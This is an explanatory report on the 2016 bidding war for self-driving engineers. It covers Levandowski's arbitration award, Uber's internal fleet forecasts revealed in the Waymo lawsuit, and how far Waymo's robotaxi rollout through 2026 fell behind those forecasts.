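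When the project became Waymo in December 2016, it replaced the old system with a uniform pay structure. Alphabet has since similarly tied part of the pay of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to Waymo's valuation. He can earn up to $260 million depending on how much Waymo's valuation per unit grows over three years, Molla reports in *Alphabet ties a portion of Sundar Pichai’s pay to Waymo*.

### The award against Levandowski

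Google began trying to recover Levandowski's pay in October 2016, about three months after the second payment. In arbitration, it accused him of disloyalty. It said he had formed a side company, later named Tyto LiDAR, while working for Google, and had recruited colleagues for Otto using confidential information about their pay. The arbitration claims did not include theft of trade secrets, which was the subject of Waymo's lawsuit and a later criminal case.

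The arbitrators ruled for Google. By Levandowski's account, they found that he had to return "every cent" of what Google had paid him, plus interest and Google's legal fees. They issued their final award in December 2019. On 4 March 2020 a court in San Francisco confirmed it and entered a judgment of $179 million, about $52 million more than he had received. He filed for bankruptcy the same day.

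The judgment required Levandowski to repay the whole bonus and more, and *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (Rosenblatt, 2020) reported that Google had clawed all of it back. But under the *Settlement Agreement* (2022) between him, Uber and Google, Levandowski personally owed Google only $25 million, which could rise to $30 million depending on what his assets sold for. Uber also paid Google a confidential amount, so it is impossible to say how much of the $179 million Google recovered.

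Levandowski had to repay his bonus because of how he had treated his employer, so the arbitrators did not need to decide whether the project had been worth $4.5 billion. The outcome would presumably have been the same if robotaxis had been on the streets by 2017.

### What the project had cost

Google spent $1.1 billion on the project between 2009 and the end of 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech*. The figure comes from the deposition of Shawn Bananzadeh, a financial analyst at Waymo. Waymo had meant to keep it secret, but it was accidentally left unredacted in a question from Uber's lawyer.

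Waymo had a reason to favour a large number, because it wanted the court to base damages on the technology's development cost. It gave the same $1.1 billion as the cost of each of several trade secrets, and Otto Trucking called Waymo's approach to damages "over the top". That is a good objection to attributing the whole programme's cost to one secret, but it does not show that the total was wrong. Bananzadeh described the $1.1 billion as the cost of the entire programme. He may have included the 2015 bonuses, but the published testimony is unclear on this.

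The reported $4.5 billion valuation was about four times this spending, so most of it must have been based on what Google thought the project would earn or could sell for.

In 2017, IEEE Spectrum called the $1.1 billion Google had spent on self-driving cars over seven years "almost a bargain" compared with the Cruise and Argo deals. The comparison is rough because Google had actually spent its money, while the Cruise figure was a headline price and the Argo figure was a commitment Ford had only just made.

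## What did the bidders expect, and by when?

Most of the companies bidding for self-driving engineers publicly predicted driverless cars by about 2021, and some gave earlier dates. A public forecast is weak evidence of what a company believes, because it can also attract investors and recruits. Internal plans are usually better evidence. Most of the bidders have kept theirs secret, but Waymo's lawsuit against Uber revealed many of Uber's internal figures and a few of Waymo's.

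### Public forecasts

The forecasts are hard to compare because the companies promised different things. Tesla's cross-country demonstration needed only one car and one successful trip, while a robotaxi service has to work every day. Lyft's forecast implied a large fleet in many cities.

| Date | Company and speaker | Forecast | Kind of claim | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google (Sergey Brin) | Ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | Public access, form unspecified | 2017 |
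| March 2015 | Google (Chris Urmson) | His team is committed to making sure his son, then 11, never needs a driving licence | Personal aim | About 2019 |
| December 2015 | Tesla (Elon Musk) | Complete autonomy in about two years | Working technology | About the end of 2017 |
| August 2016 | Ford (Mark Fields) | A fully autonomous car, built in high volume, in a commercial ride service | City service | 2021 |
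| September 2016 | Lyft (John Zimmer) | Autonomous cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Mass market | 2021 |
| October 2016 | Tesla (Elon Musk) | A car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | Demonstration | End of 2017 |
| October 2016 | Uber (Travis Kalanick) | Self-driving vehicles will not replace human drivers for a number of years | Mass market | No date |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | City service | 2019 |
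| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars for its driverless service in the first two years of production | Large fleet | About 2022 |

Ford promised only a "Level 4" car, the industry's term for one that needs no human driver but works only in certain places or conditions. (A Level 5 car would work anywhere a person could drive.) Ford could therefore have kept this promise with a service confined to a few carefully mapped districts.

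General Motors gave its 2019 date in a presentation to investors, whom a company can't knowingly mislead without legal risk. That makes the date somewhat better evidence of what the company expected than a conference speech would be. But the presentation came 20 months after General Motors agreed to buy Cruise, so it doesn't show what the company expected when it settled the price.

By the summer of 2016, the year 2021 was a popular target for self-driving cars. The date was close enough to impress investors, but nobody would be able to check it for five years. SiliconANGLE (2016) noted that BMW and its partner Intel had also chosen 2021, and asked what solid proof anyone had that they could do better than Tesla, one of whose cars had been in a fatal crash that year.

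Uber was more cautious in public than its rivals. The Verge's *Uber CEO says self-driving cars won't replace human drivers* (2016) reported Kalanick's remark that people misunderstood how the technology would roll out. Two months earlier, he had argued that the number of human drivers might rise even as their share of trips fell, according to Business Insider's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick says its self-driving cars will create more jobs*. Uber's engineering director, however, had told Bloomberg that the goal was "to wean us off having drivers in the cars". Lyft and Tesla had reasons to make the rollout sound fast, but Kalanick had a reason to make it sound slow, because he depended on roughly 1.5 million drivers who might have left if he had told them he would soon replace them.

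### Uber's internal figures

Many of Uber's internal forecasts became public in March 2019, when the court unsealed Bratic (2017), *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic*. Uber had hired Bratic, an accountant, to answer Waymo's claim for damages. Waymo's expert had used one of Uber's projections to argue that a single trade secret was worth up to $1.859 billion, while Bratic valued all the disputed secrets at no more than $605,000. Bratic therefore had a reason to make Uber's forecasts look unreliable, so the documents and testimony he quotes are more useful than his conclusions.

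The figures came from different people, who produced them for different purposes:

| Date | Figure | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 or earlier | 100,000 driverless cars by 2020 | Travis Kalanick | Directive to the engineers |
| November 2015 | 13 cities by 2022 | Data analytics team | Scenario |
| January 2016 | No safety driver by 2020 | John Bares, head of the Pittsburgh team | Engineering goal |
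| January 2016 | $836 million to $2.61 billion from launching one or two years sooner | Nina Qi, corporate development | Estimate made during the Otto talks |
| May 2016 | 13,000 vehicles in 2019 | Project Rubicon | Scenario |
| September 2016 | More than 75,000 vehicles | Project Rubicon | Scenario |

#### The 13,000 and 75,000 vehicles

Project Rubicon was Uber's financial model of a self-driving business. Users could change assumptions, such as how quickly the technology would improve or costs would fall, and see how the projected numbers of vehicles and cities changed. Eric Meyhofer, who was running Uber's self-driving unit when he testified in August 2017, called it "a set of knobs you turn". Asked why the analysts had picked 13 cities, he said that he didn't know and that "this isn't our roadmap".

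Waymo's lawyer asked Meyhofer whether some breakthrough between May and September 2016 explained the rise from 13,000 vehicles to over 75,000. Meyhofer replied that the analysts had changed their assumptions from one report to the next. The lawyer gave no year for the larger number. Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn't believe in Uber's self-driving taxis*, quoting Fast Company, treats that number as a new forecast for 2019, but FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* gives 2022. If 2022 is correct, part of the nearly sixfold increase comes from three more years of growth.

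Meyhofer's testimony can't settle whether anyone at Uber believed these numbers, because it helped his employer. The presentations are better evidence, because Uber's staff wrote them before Waymo sued. The analysts plainly did not regard 75,000 vehicles as a firm prediction. Two of the presentations carried a red box warning that the results were "highly speculative", and the one from September 2016 added, "Uncertainty is high; range is wide."

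Mind Matters goes too far in concluding that Uber had no faith in its forecasts. An analyst who writes "range is wide" may still think 75,000 vehicles quite possible. Mind Matters also seems to overstate the evidence in claiming that nobody vetted the figures, since the testimony about a lack of review concerns Qi's slide, not all of Rubicon.

#### The 2020 targets

Bares's goal of removing the safety driver by 2020 probably influenced Uber's decisions more than the scenarios did. After meeting Anthony Levandowski in January 2016, Bares noted that a day with him "could save us months towards 2020", and that the programme was costing $20 million a month, so every month saved was worth that much. He was writing for himself, not for investors or a court, and he treated 2020 as his team's target date.

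Kalanick's directive was far more ambitious. He wanted 100,000 driverless cars on the road by 2020, and Bares testified that his team had already fallen behind when he invited Levandowski's group to Pittsburgh, Courthouse News reported. At the time, Google was driving 15,000 miles a week on real roads and Uber was driving none. Bares said he was "in a pretty low place". Kalanick testified that he became unhappy with the pace of development, according to BNN Bloomberg (2018).

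A directive shows what a chief executive wants, and some chief executives set deadlines they privately expect their staff to miss. The analysts may also have worked backwards from Kalanick's target, though no document proves it. Meyhofer said the purpose of turning the knobs was to understand the "parameters that you need to try to meet", and a fleet of 75,000 is much closer to the target of 100,000 than one of 13,000 is.

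Uber's cars were still far from ready. Leaked documents from March 2017 showed that safety drivers were taking over about once every 0.8 miles (Fortune 2017). Many of those interventions may have been minor, but a robotaxi has no driver to make even minor ones. That July, Emil Michael, who had recently left as Uber's head of business development, testified that earning revenue without a safety driver was "still years away". Bratic, citing Gautam Gupta's testimony, adds that Uber had made no plans for introducing a robotaxi service because it could not tell what regulators would allow. It is hard to believe that a company with no such plans in August 2017 still expected to have 100,000 robotaxis by the end of 2020.

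#### What a year's lead was worth

Qi's slide is the closest link between Uber's expectations and the price of engineers. Bares and a colleague, Brian McClendon, had told her they thought buying Levandowski's company would speed up Uber's programme, but could not say what that would be worth. She used a version of the Rubicon model to compare Uber's profits with and without the speed-up, and converted the difference into its value in January 2016. The profits in her calculation began in 2018. Her presentation is probably the source of reports, including one in Vice, that Uber expected driverless cars to be profitable by that year.

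Her results appear in Judge Alsup's order. If Uber covered 13 cities by 2022, launching one year sooner was worth $836 million and two years sooner $1.69 billion. With 30 cities, the figures were $1.585 billion and $2.61 billion. On the 13-city assumption, saving Uber about ten months would have covered Otto's $680 million headline price.

Qi reduced the value of future profits by 15% for each year of waiting. Suppose that everything in her calculation had happened five years later. The value of a one-year lead with 13 cities would have been:

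$836 million ÷ 1.15⁵ ≈ $416 million

With 30 cities and the same five-year delay, a year's lead is worth about $788 million, close to her original figure for 13 cities and no delay. Someone who knew only that Uber valued a year's lead at around $800 million could not have told whether the company expected a modest business soon or a larger one five years later.

The slide doesn't show why Uber agreed to pay what it did. Qi testified that, as far as she knew, nobody reviewed her analysis and that "it was never talked about again". The judge allowed Waymo to show it to the jury as possible evidence of Uber's expectations, but the companies settled before the jury could decide. The numbers were also rough. The same slides valued Google's whole self-driving division at $2.1 billion, less than Qi's highest figure for a two-year lead and less than half of the $4.5 billion at which Google reportedly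 valued the project.

Bares had lost his optimism by the time the purchase went through. He testified that his expectation that the deal would advance Uber's work lasted only "for a three- to four-week period, starting in early January 2016", and that by August he expected a setback. His testimony suited Uber's case, and he had clashed with Levandowski over how to run the team. But if he was telling the truth, Uber completed a $680 million purchase that its head of self-driving thought would slow it down.

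### What Waymo's documents show

Waymo's internal papers contain less about dates than about what could go wrong. "Chauffeur Valuation Risk Factors" lists the risks that the company could not solve all the software problems or make the whole system reliable enough, that the technology would stay too expensive, that customers would reject it, and that regulators would forbid it. The title suggests that Google prepared the list for the valuations used to set its engineers' bonuses, and Google had a reason to keep those valuations low. Any careful company would make such a list anyway, and Waymo's doesn't show how likely the company thought each failure was.

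Waymo also projected its profits more than ten years ahead. Ming Su, a former finance manager there, testified that the aim was "to present a potential outcome of the future" and not necessarily to be accurate. Su said that when nobody had an answer, a leader might set a target for the forecasters to use. In a March 2017 presentation, the company counted about 20 major obstacles to expanding a robotaxi service and predicted many more.

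The law was one of the things Waymo could not forecast. Ron Medford, its safety director, testified in August 2017 that he did not know when California would allow the company's cars on public roads without drivers. A company could have forecast its engineering progress accurately and still been wrong about when it would carry its first paying passenger.

### Why Kalanick thought Uber had to compete

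Kalanick was much clearer about what Uber could lose than about when it might happen. He told Business Insider in August 2016 (*Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*) that if Uber was not at least tied for first, the leader would introduce a far cheaper or better ride-sharing network, and "then Uber is no longer a thing". A competitor with no drivers to pay could have charged much less than Uber. Fortune (2016) attributed Uber's aggression to Kalanick's belief that he was playing a zero-sum game.

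This statement is about what was at stake, and if true, it would hold whether the competitor appeared in 2018 or 2030. At the event where Kalanick called self-driving technology "existential" for Uber, he also said that replacing drivers would take years. Someone who believed both could reasonably have spent heavily in 2016, since building a competing system would also take years and a rival might hire the few people able to do it.

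Kalanick may have exaggerated the danger to justify buying Otto or to motivate his staff. But his reasoning fits Uber's position better than it fits the other bidders'. As FreightWaves pointed out, Google had its search business and General Motors could go on making vehicles, whereas a cheaper robotaxi network would have threatened almost all of Uber's business. Uber would therefore have been willing to pay more than Google or General Motors for the same engineers, even if all three had expected robotaxis in the same year.

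### People who expected a longer wait

Urmson is best remembered for his hope that his son would never need a licence, but he gave a more careful forecast a year later, while still leading Google's project. At the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March 2016, he said that newspaper predictions ranged from three years to thirty, and that the truth was a bit of both. He expected the cars to arrive first in places with good weather and easy roads, then spread gradually to harder ones. By the end of that year he was building his own self-driving company, so he evidently did not think a long wait made it a bad business.

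Tesla doubted that self-driving teams were worth these prices. On 26 January 2017 it sued Urmson, his new company Aurora, and Sterling Anderson, the former director of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance programme. *Tesla Sues Former Employee and Ex-Director of Google Self-Driving Project* (Korosec, 2017) reports the main allegations, including that Anderson had tried to recruit at least a dozen Tesla engineers and had taken confidential information. To explain his motive, Tesla's lawyers described a "get-rich-quick environment" in which traditional carmakers, rushing to catch up, were buying small teams with "little more than demoware", or software that works in a demonstration but isn't a finished product. Business Insider's *Tesla just took a major shot at Uber's purchase of Otto* quotes their main example, Cruise, a 40-person firm for which General Motors had paid nearly $1 billion.

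The complaint was partly an advertisement for Tesla, and it used headline prices. Still, Tesla was competing for these engineers itself, and it said in court that its rivals had overpaid for them. Electrek (2017) noted in its report on the lawsuit that Tesla had a more aggressive timeline for full autonomy than any other company, so its objection to the prices did not come from a belief that robotaxis were far away.

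#### Toyota's $1 billion

Toyota committed more than $1 billion while its head of research warned that full autonomy was a long way off. In September 2015 Kiyotaka Ise, a senior managing officer, announced $50 million over five years for joint research centres at Stanford and MIT, and introduced Gill Pratt, a former DARPA programme manager, as the director of the work. Ise (2015) called him a leader in the field in *Remarks by TMC Senior Managing Officer Kiyotaka Ise at the Press Conference*. Two months later Toyota (2015) announced another $1 billion over five years for the Toyota Research Institute, a new company that Pratt would run.

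The institute was to open in January 2016 with 200 employees at a site near Stanford, according to R&D World's *Toyota invests $1B in Artificial Intelligence in US* (2015). The budget came to about $1 million a year per employee, but it also had to cover buildings, computers, test cars and a second site near MIT. Toyota also wanted the institute to work on robotics and artificial intelligence more generally, so only part of the money was for self-driving cars.

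Toyota's own product plans were modest. In October 2015 it said it aimed to start selling cars by around 2020 that could drive themselves on highways, with a person still in the driver's seat. Pratt explained his caution at the CES electronics show in January 2016, the month the institute opened. He said most of what the industry had achieved was relatively easy because most driving is easy. He said the institute would work on the hard part.

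At the same show a year later, he said more bluntly that nobody in the car or technology industries was close to Level 5, and that reaching it would take many years and far more testing than anyone had done. But he thought it very likely that several manufacturers would have Level 4 cars running in specific places within a decade. A limited robotaxi service in the early 2020s would not have surprised him, but unlike Lyft, he clearly did not expect driverless cars to take over city streets by 2021.

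Pratt may have had his own reasons for caution. Toyota had started later than Google, and a company that starts late benefits if people expect the work to take a long time. He also ran a research laboratory, which is easier to justify if the remaining problems are hard. But he had already set out his view when the institute opened, before any of the deadlines had passed, and Toyota went ahead with the full $1 billion. Ford, which had promised a commercial service by 2021, committed up to $1 billion to Argo AI a month after Pratt's second speech.

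## When did robotaxis arrive, and how late were they?

Robotaxis arrived in October 2020, when Waymo let the public hire driverless cars in a few suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. The service was tiny, but it began in time for the 2021 deadlines several bidders had announced. Waymo did not reach 13 cities until September 2026, and no operator yet has a fleet as large as the one Uber's analysts modelled in 2016.

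### Waymo's route from Phoenix to 15 cities

Waymo first sold rides in December 2018, to a few hundred invited customers near Phoenix. These cars still had a safety driver, so they were not yet robotaxis. Over the next two years, Waymo gave some customers rides without a safety driver and then opened the driverless service to the public.

| Date | Place | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Phoenix suburbs | Paid rides for invited customers, with a safety driver |
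| October 2020 | Phoenix suburbs | Driverless rides for the public |
| August 2023 | San Francisco | State permission to charge for driverless rides across the city, day and night |
| June 2024 | San Francisco | End of the waiting list |
| November 2024 | Los Angeles | Driverless rides for the public |
| 2025 | Austin and Atlanta | Driverless rides booked through Uber's app |
| November 2025 | Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway rides for the public |
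| 1 September 2026 | Denver, San Diego and Tampa | Driverless rides for the public |
| 14 September 2026 | Las Vegas | Driverless rides for the public |

The long gap in the table is between the second and fourth rows. Waymo had a working public service in 2020, but it didn't open rides in San Francisco to everyone until nearly four years later.

After that the service grew quickly, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the previous year's total, and over 400,000 a week by February 2026. Waymo then served six large metropolitan areas.

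Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) that the three openings on 1 September brought the number of cities to 14. Chen (2026), in *Waymo's Robotaxis Are Now Available In Las Vegas*, dates the fifteenth city to 14 September. In November Aguilar Prieto (2026) gave a count of 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, while Potter gave 15 metro areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Some of the difference may come from how people group neighbouring places.

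### The service in late 2026

California has the most detailed public figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, based on the state regulator's data. That is about 357,000 a week and 50% more than in September 2025. September was Waymo's busiest month in the state, but the weekly rate was only about 8% above the previous peak in April, because rides had fallen over the summer.

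Waymo's cars in California had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of their miles that quarter, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Total mileage rose 18% while rides fell 3%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that Waymo may have been preparing cars for new territory, or that a long break from freeways had left the cars poorly distributed. The first would be the most worrying for Waymo, since the other two should be temporary.

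Waymo had aimed to provide one million rides a week across the country by the end of 2026. In mid-November it reported more than half a million, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. To meet its target, it would have had to almost double its rides in about six weeks, which looks very unlikely given its growth in California since April. At half a million rides a week, its 4,488 cars would average about 16 rides a day each. At that rate, it would need roughly 9,000 cars to provide a million rides a week.

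California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". On 5 November three of the cars had entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May, after its cars drove into construction zones, and had resumed them at the end of July.

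The ban applies only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides in all five markets that had them. The cars still run on ordinary streets, and Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV has set no date for lifting the ban and first wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Later in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo had no final remedy for the freeway problem when it filed the recall (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

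Other companies also run robotaxi services. Tesla began selling rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. By October 2026, its Houston service zone covered roughly 250 square miles, about as much as Waymo added across five of its markets in a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Zoox, one of the start-ups that competed for engineers, carries passengers in Las Vegas in a vehicle without a steering wheel. In China, Baidu started charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, and reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Pony.ai and WeRide also operate in several Chinese cities.

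### Measuring the delay

The table below compares forecasts from the bidding years with what happened. Most of the companies were predicting their own success, but the table counts a forecast as met when any company first achieved it, since the question is when the technology arrived.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars (Google) | 2017 | Waymo near Phoenix, October 2020 | About 3 years |
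| A commercial driverless ride service (Ford) | 2021 | Waymo near Phoenix, October 2020 | None |
| Robotaxis at scale in dense cities (General Motors) | 2019 | Waymo opened San Francisco to everyone in June 2024 | 4 to 5 years |
| 13 cities (Uber) | 2022 | Waymo, September 2026 | About 4 years |
| 13,000 vehicles (Uber) | 2019 | Waymo had 4,488 in November 2026 | 7 years so far |
| More than 75,000 vehicles (Uber) | 2019 or 2022 | Waymo had 4,488 in November 2026 | 4 or 7 years so far |
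| Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars (Lyft) | 2021 | Nowhere near | 5 years so far |

Ford's row is generous, because Ford also promised to build the car in high volume, and no company was doing that in 2021. General Motors could argue that its row is harsh, because its subsidiary Cruise was charging for driverless rides in part of San Francisco by June 2022. But Cruise was using only a few dozen cars, which is hard to call "at scale".

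#### Thirteen cities

Uber's forecast of 13 cities by 2022 is the clearest comparison because it gave both a number and a date. Waymo reached 13 in September 2026, by both the lower and the higher count of its markets. The delay was three years and eight months if "by 2022" meant the end of that year, or four years and eight months if it meant the beginning.

But counting cities overstates the size of Waymo's service. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a fleet breakdown that he credits to Bloomberg. It lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio. The Las Vegas service initially covered about 24 square miles around the Strip. An Uber driver in 2016 would take a passenger almost anywhere in a metropolitan area, and Uber's analysts were presumably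 imagining something closer to that.

#### Seventy-five thousand vehicles

Waymo's 4,488 vehicles are about 6% of the 75,000 in Uber's September 2016 scenario, and about a third of the 13,000 in the scenario from four months earlier. Even if other operators brought the world's robotaxi fleet to three times the size of Waymo's, it would be under 14,000 vehicles, roughly the number Uber had modelled having by itself in 2019.

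Waymo's growth gives a rough idea of how much longer 75,000 might take. A recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles. If that was the whole fleet at the time, it grew by 16% in a little over five months:

4,488 ÷ 3,871 ≈ 1.16

At the same compound rate, Waymo would reach 75,000 vehicles in about 2035. That would make Uber's scenario 13 years late if its date was 2022, or 16 years late if it was 2019. The growth rate could easily change, since Waymo is now adding a new van and plans to enter many more cities, so 2035 is not a reliable forecast. But the same company can be about four years behind by number of cities and more than a decade behind by number of cars.

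Lyft's forecast was even further off. Waymo's half a million rides a week come to 26 million a year, while Lyft provided more than 800 million rides in 2024. Even if every Waymo passenger had booked through Lyft, about 97% of Lyft's rides would have had a human driver.

#### Whose forecasts were right

The people who expected a gradual rollout forecast it well. Chris Urmson had predicted that the cars would come first to a place with good weather and easy roads, and Waymo did begin in the dry, wide-streeted suburbs of Phoenix and took years to open in San Francisco. Toyota's Gill Pratt expected limited services within a decade, and they arrived in time. Travis Kalanick's cautious public statements were much more accurate than the target he set his engineers.

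Someone could have read the high prices of 2016 as a sign that a first robotaxi service was about four years away, which was right, or that driving for a living was about to end, which was badly wrong.

### Why a good demonstration came years before a service

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype that had no steering wheel. Waymo opened its service to the public in Austin in March 2025, more than nine years later. Google had chosen Mahan's trip and prepared for it, whereas taxi customers can ask to go almost anywhere.

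#### Rare events

A short demonstration is a poor test of reliability. If a car makes a serious mistake once in every 100 miles on average, it will still finish a 10-mile demonstration without one about nine times out of ten:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A large fleet often encounters rare situations. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, so a mistake that its software made once every million miles would have happened about 33 times in those three months. Expanding to new cities adds situations that the engineers haven't seen. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars repeatedly encountering events that their software isn't prepared for.

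The freeway closures show how long one such problem can persist. Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* that the June recall followed more than a dozen entries into closed construction zones, and that Waymo responded with a software update. According to Hale, the November recall followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. A human driver would usually understand a row of cones, but Waymo's cars were still making these mistakes after the company had worked on self-driving cars for 17 years.

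In August 2026 Waymo called the idea of developing a driver-assistance system into full self-driving a "false summit" (Lambert 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo was criticising a competitor's strategy, so the remark is partly marketing. But it describes a mistake many people made in 2016, when they saw cars that could handle most roads and assumed the rest would follow soon.

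#### Proof of safety

A company also has to show that its cars are safe, which can take much longer than making them safe. Road crashes in the United States kill about one person for every 80 million miles of driving. If a robotaxi were exactly as dangerous as that, it would still have about a 5% chance of covering three times the distance, 240 million miles, without a death:

e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

A company would therefore need about 240 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower death rate than the average driver. Google's cars had driven a little over a million autonomous miles by the end of 2015. Waymo had passed 300 million by late October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). So nobody could have had this kind of evidence in the years of the highest bids, however good the cars were.

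Companies can learn faster from less serious crashes because there are more of them. Waymo says it has 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in that comparison, but the collisions of any kind it reported in California also fell, from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, even though it drove more miles. The DMV did not treat a good average as sufficient, since a car that is safer than a person overall can still endanger people working in a closed lane.

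#### Maps and remote helpers

Waymo has to prepare each new area before it can open there, while a demonstration needs this work for only one route. Waymo spent months mapping Las Vegas, according to Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (2026). AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes the same process in Germany, starting with mapping and then tests with specialist drivers at the wheel.

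Mapping probably explains less of the delay now than it did in 2018, when Waymo was still learning how to map cities. Waymo went from six metropolitan areas to 15 between February and September 2026. It could not have done that if each city still took years of separate work.

A service without drivers also needs people to help cars that get stuck. Waymo's remote staff dealt with 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter, about one for every 200 miles driven. In March 2017, Uber's safety drivers were taking over more than once a mile. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but someone who has to intervene in one car every minute or two can't also look after many others.

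Hubbard found that these stops rise with the distance a fleet drives, whether or not the cars are carrying passengers. At the same rate, a fleet of 75,000 would have needed help more than ten times as often as Waymo's does now. As Waymo grows, it will have to hire many more helpers or reduce how often its cars need them.

#### Permits

Regulators caused some of the delay, but not the early part. Arizona did little to restrict driverless cars, yet Waymo kept safety drivers in its commercial service there until it was ready to remove them. If the law had been the main problem before 2020, Waymo could have started driverless service in Phoenix much earlier.

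Permission mattered more afterwards, especially in California, where one agency licenses the cars and another licenses the taxi service. The taxi regulator approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego in mid-August 2026, and Waymo opened service there on 1 September, so it was evidently ready and waiting for approval.

Waymo has faced a longer delay in London, where it planned to start commercial rides in September 2026. One British agency must first list the vehicle as safe for self-driving in London, another must issue a passenger permit, and the city's transport authority must consent. None of the three had done so by late August. Christina Calderato, the transport authority's director of strategy, said in July that she did not think "we are in a rush" to publish guidelines.

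#### The cost of the cars

Google could spend freely on a prototype, but a taxi has to earn back what it cost. Waymo doesn't publish what it pays for each vehicle. If a car with all its sensors and computers cost $100,000, a fleet of 75,000 would cost $7.5 billion, not counting depots, charging or remote staff. Uber's budget for its self-driving programme in early 2016 was $20 million a month, enough to buy 200 such cars a month.

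Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October, so it can now afford a much larger fleet. It has also begun using the Ojai, a van made by the Chinese-owned manufacturer Zeekr. Ojais make up most of its fleet in Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas. But the business is still expensive to run. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet doesn't say how much of that loss was Waymo's. If most of it was, Waymo would have good reason to get more paying passengers into its existing cars before buying tens of thousands more.

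## What did the buyers get for their money?

Uber, General Motors and Ford all stopped developing robotaxis themselves, after spending far more on their self-driving teams than they had paid to acquire them. Before the deals failed, though, outside investors valued those teams at many times the purchase price for several years, which made each deal look like a success.

### Uber

Uber got no technology for the $245 million in shares it gave Waymo to settle the lawsuit in February 2018. It also had to promise to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit*).

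On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing on public roads until December. In July it closed its self-driving truck unit, less than two years after buying Otto.

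Investors still bought into Uber's self-driving unit in April 2019, though it had no commercial service. Toyota and the parts maker Denso together put in $667 million, and SoftBank put in $333 million. The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber's Advanced Technologies Group* (2020), which was more than ten times Otto's headline price.

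By late 2020 Uber's self-driving unit was spending about $500 million a year and was due to run out of cash by the end of 2021, according to Tech Brew's *Uber Reportedly in Talks to Sell ATG, Its Self-Driving Division*. In December Uber agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, Chris Urmson's company. The Information put the total spending at $2.5 billion over five years, for a car that still could not go more than half a mile without a problem. In early 2017 safety drivers had been taking over about every 0.8 miles. The two figures may count different things, but both show that the car was not close to driving on its own.

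Uber also had to invest $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, report that it received 26% of the company, and that the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion. On those figures, Uber's share of the unit was worth:

0.26 × $10 billion − $0.4 billion = $2.2 billion

The $10 billion was only an estimate from the two companies' own deal, so it is weak evidence that the loss on $2.5 billion of spending was small. Investors had valued Aurora at $2.5 billion in 2019, according to *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* (Crowe, 2020). Aurora's shares fell from about $10 when they began trading in November 2021 to below $2 by the end of 2022, so Uber's $2.2 billion had lost most of its value.

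Travis Kalanick said that Uber would cease to matter if a rival developed self-driving technology first. Waymo developed it first, and in Austin and Atlanta its customers book rides through Uber's app. Kalanick's fear may still come true, but Uber has gone six years without developing a self-driving system of its own. In July 2025 it announced a robotaxi programme for which it committed to at least 20,000 vehicles from the carmaker Lucid, with a self-driving system from the start-up Nuro, and agreed to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the two companies.

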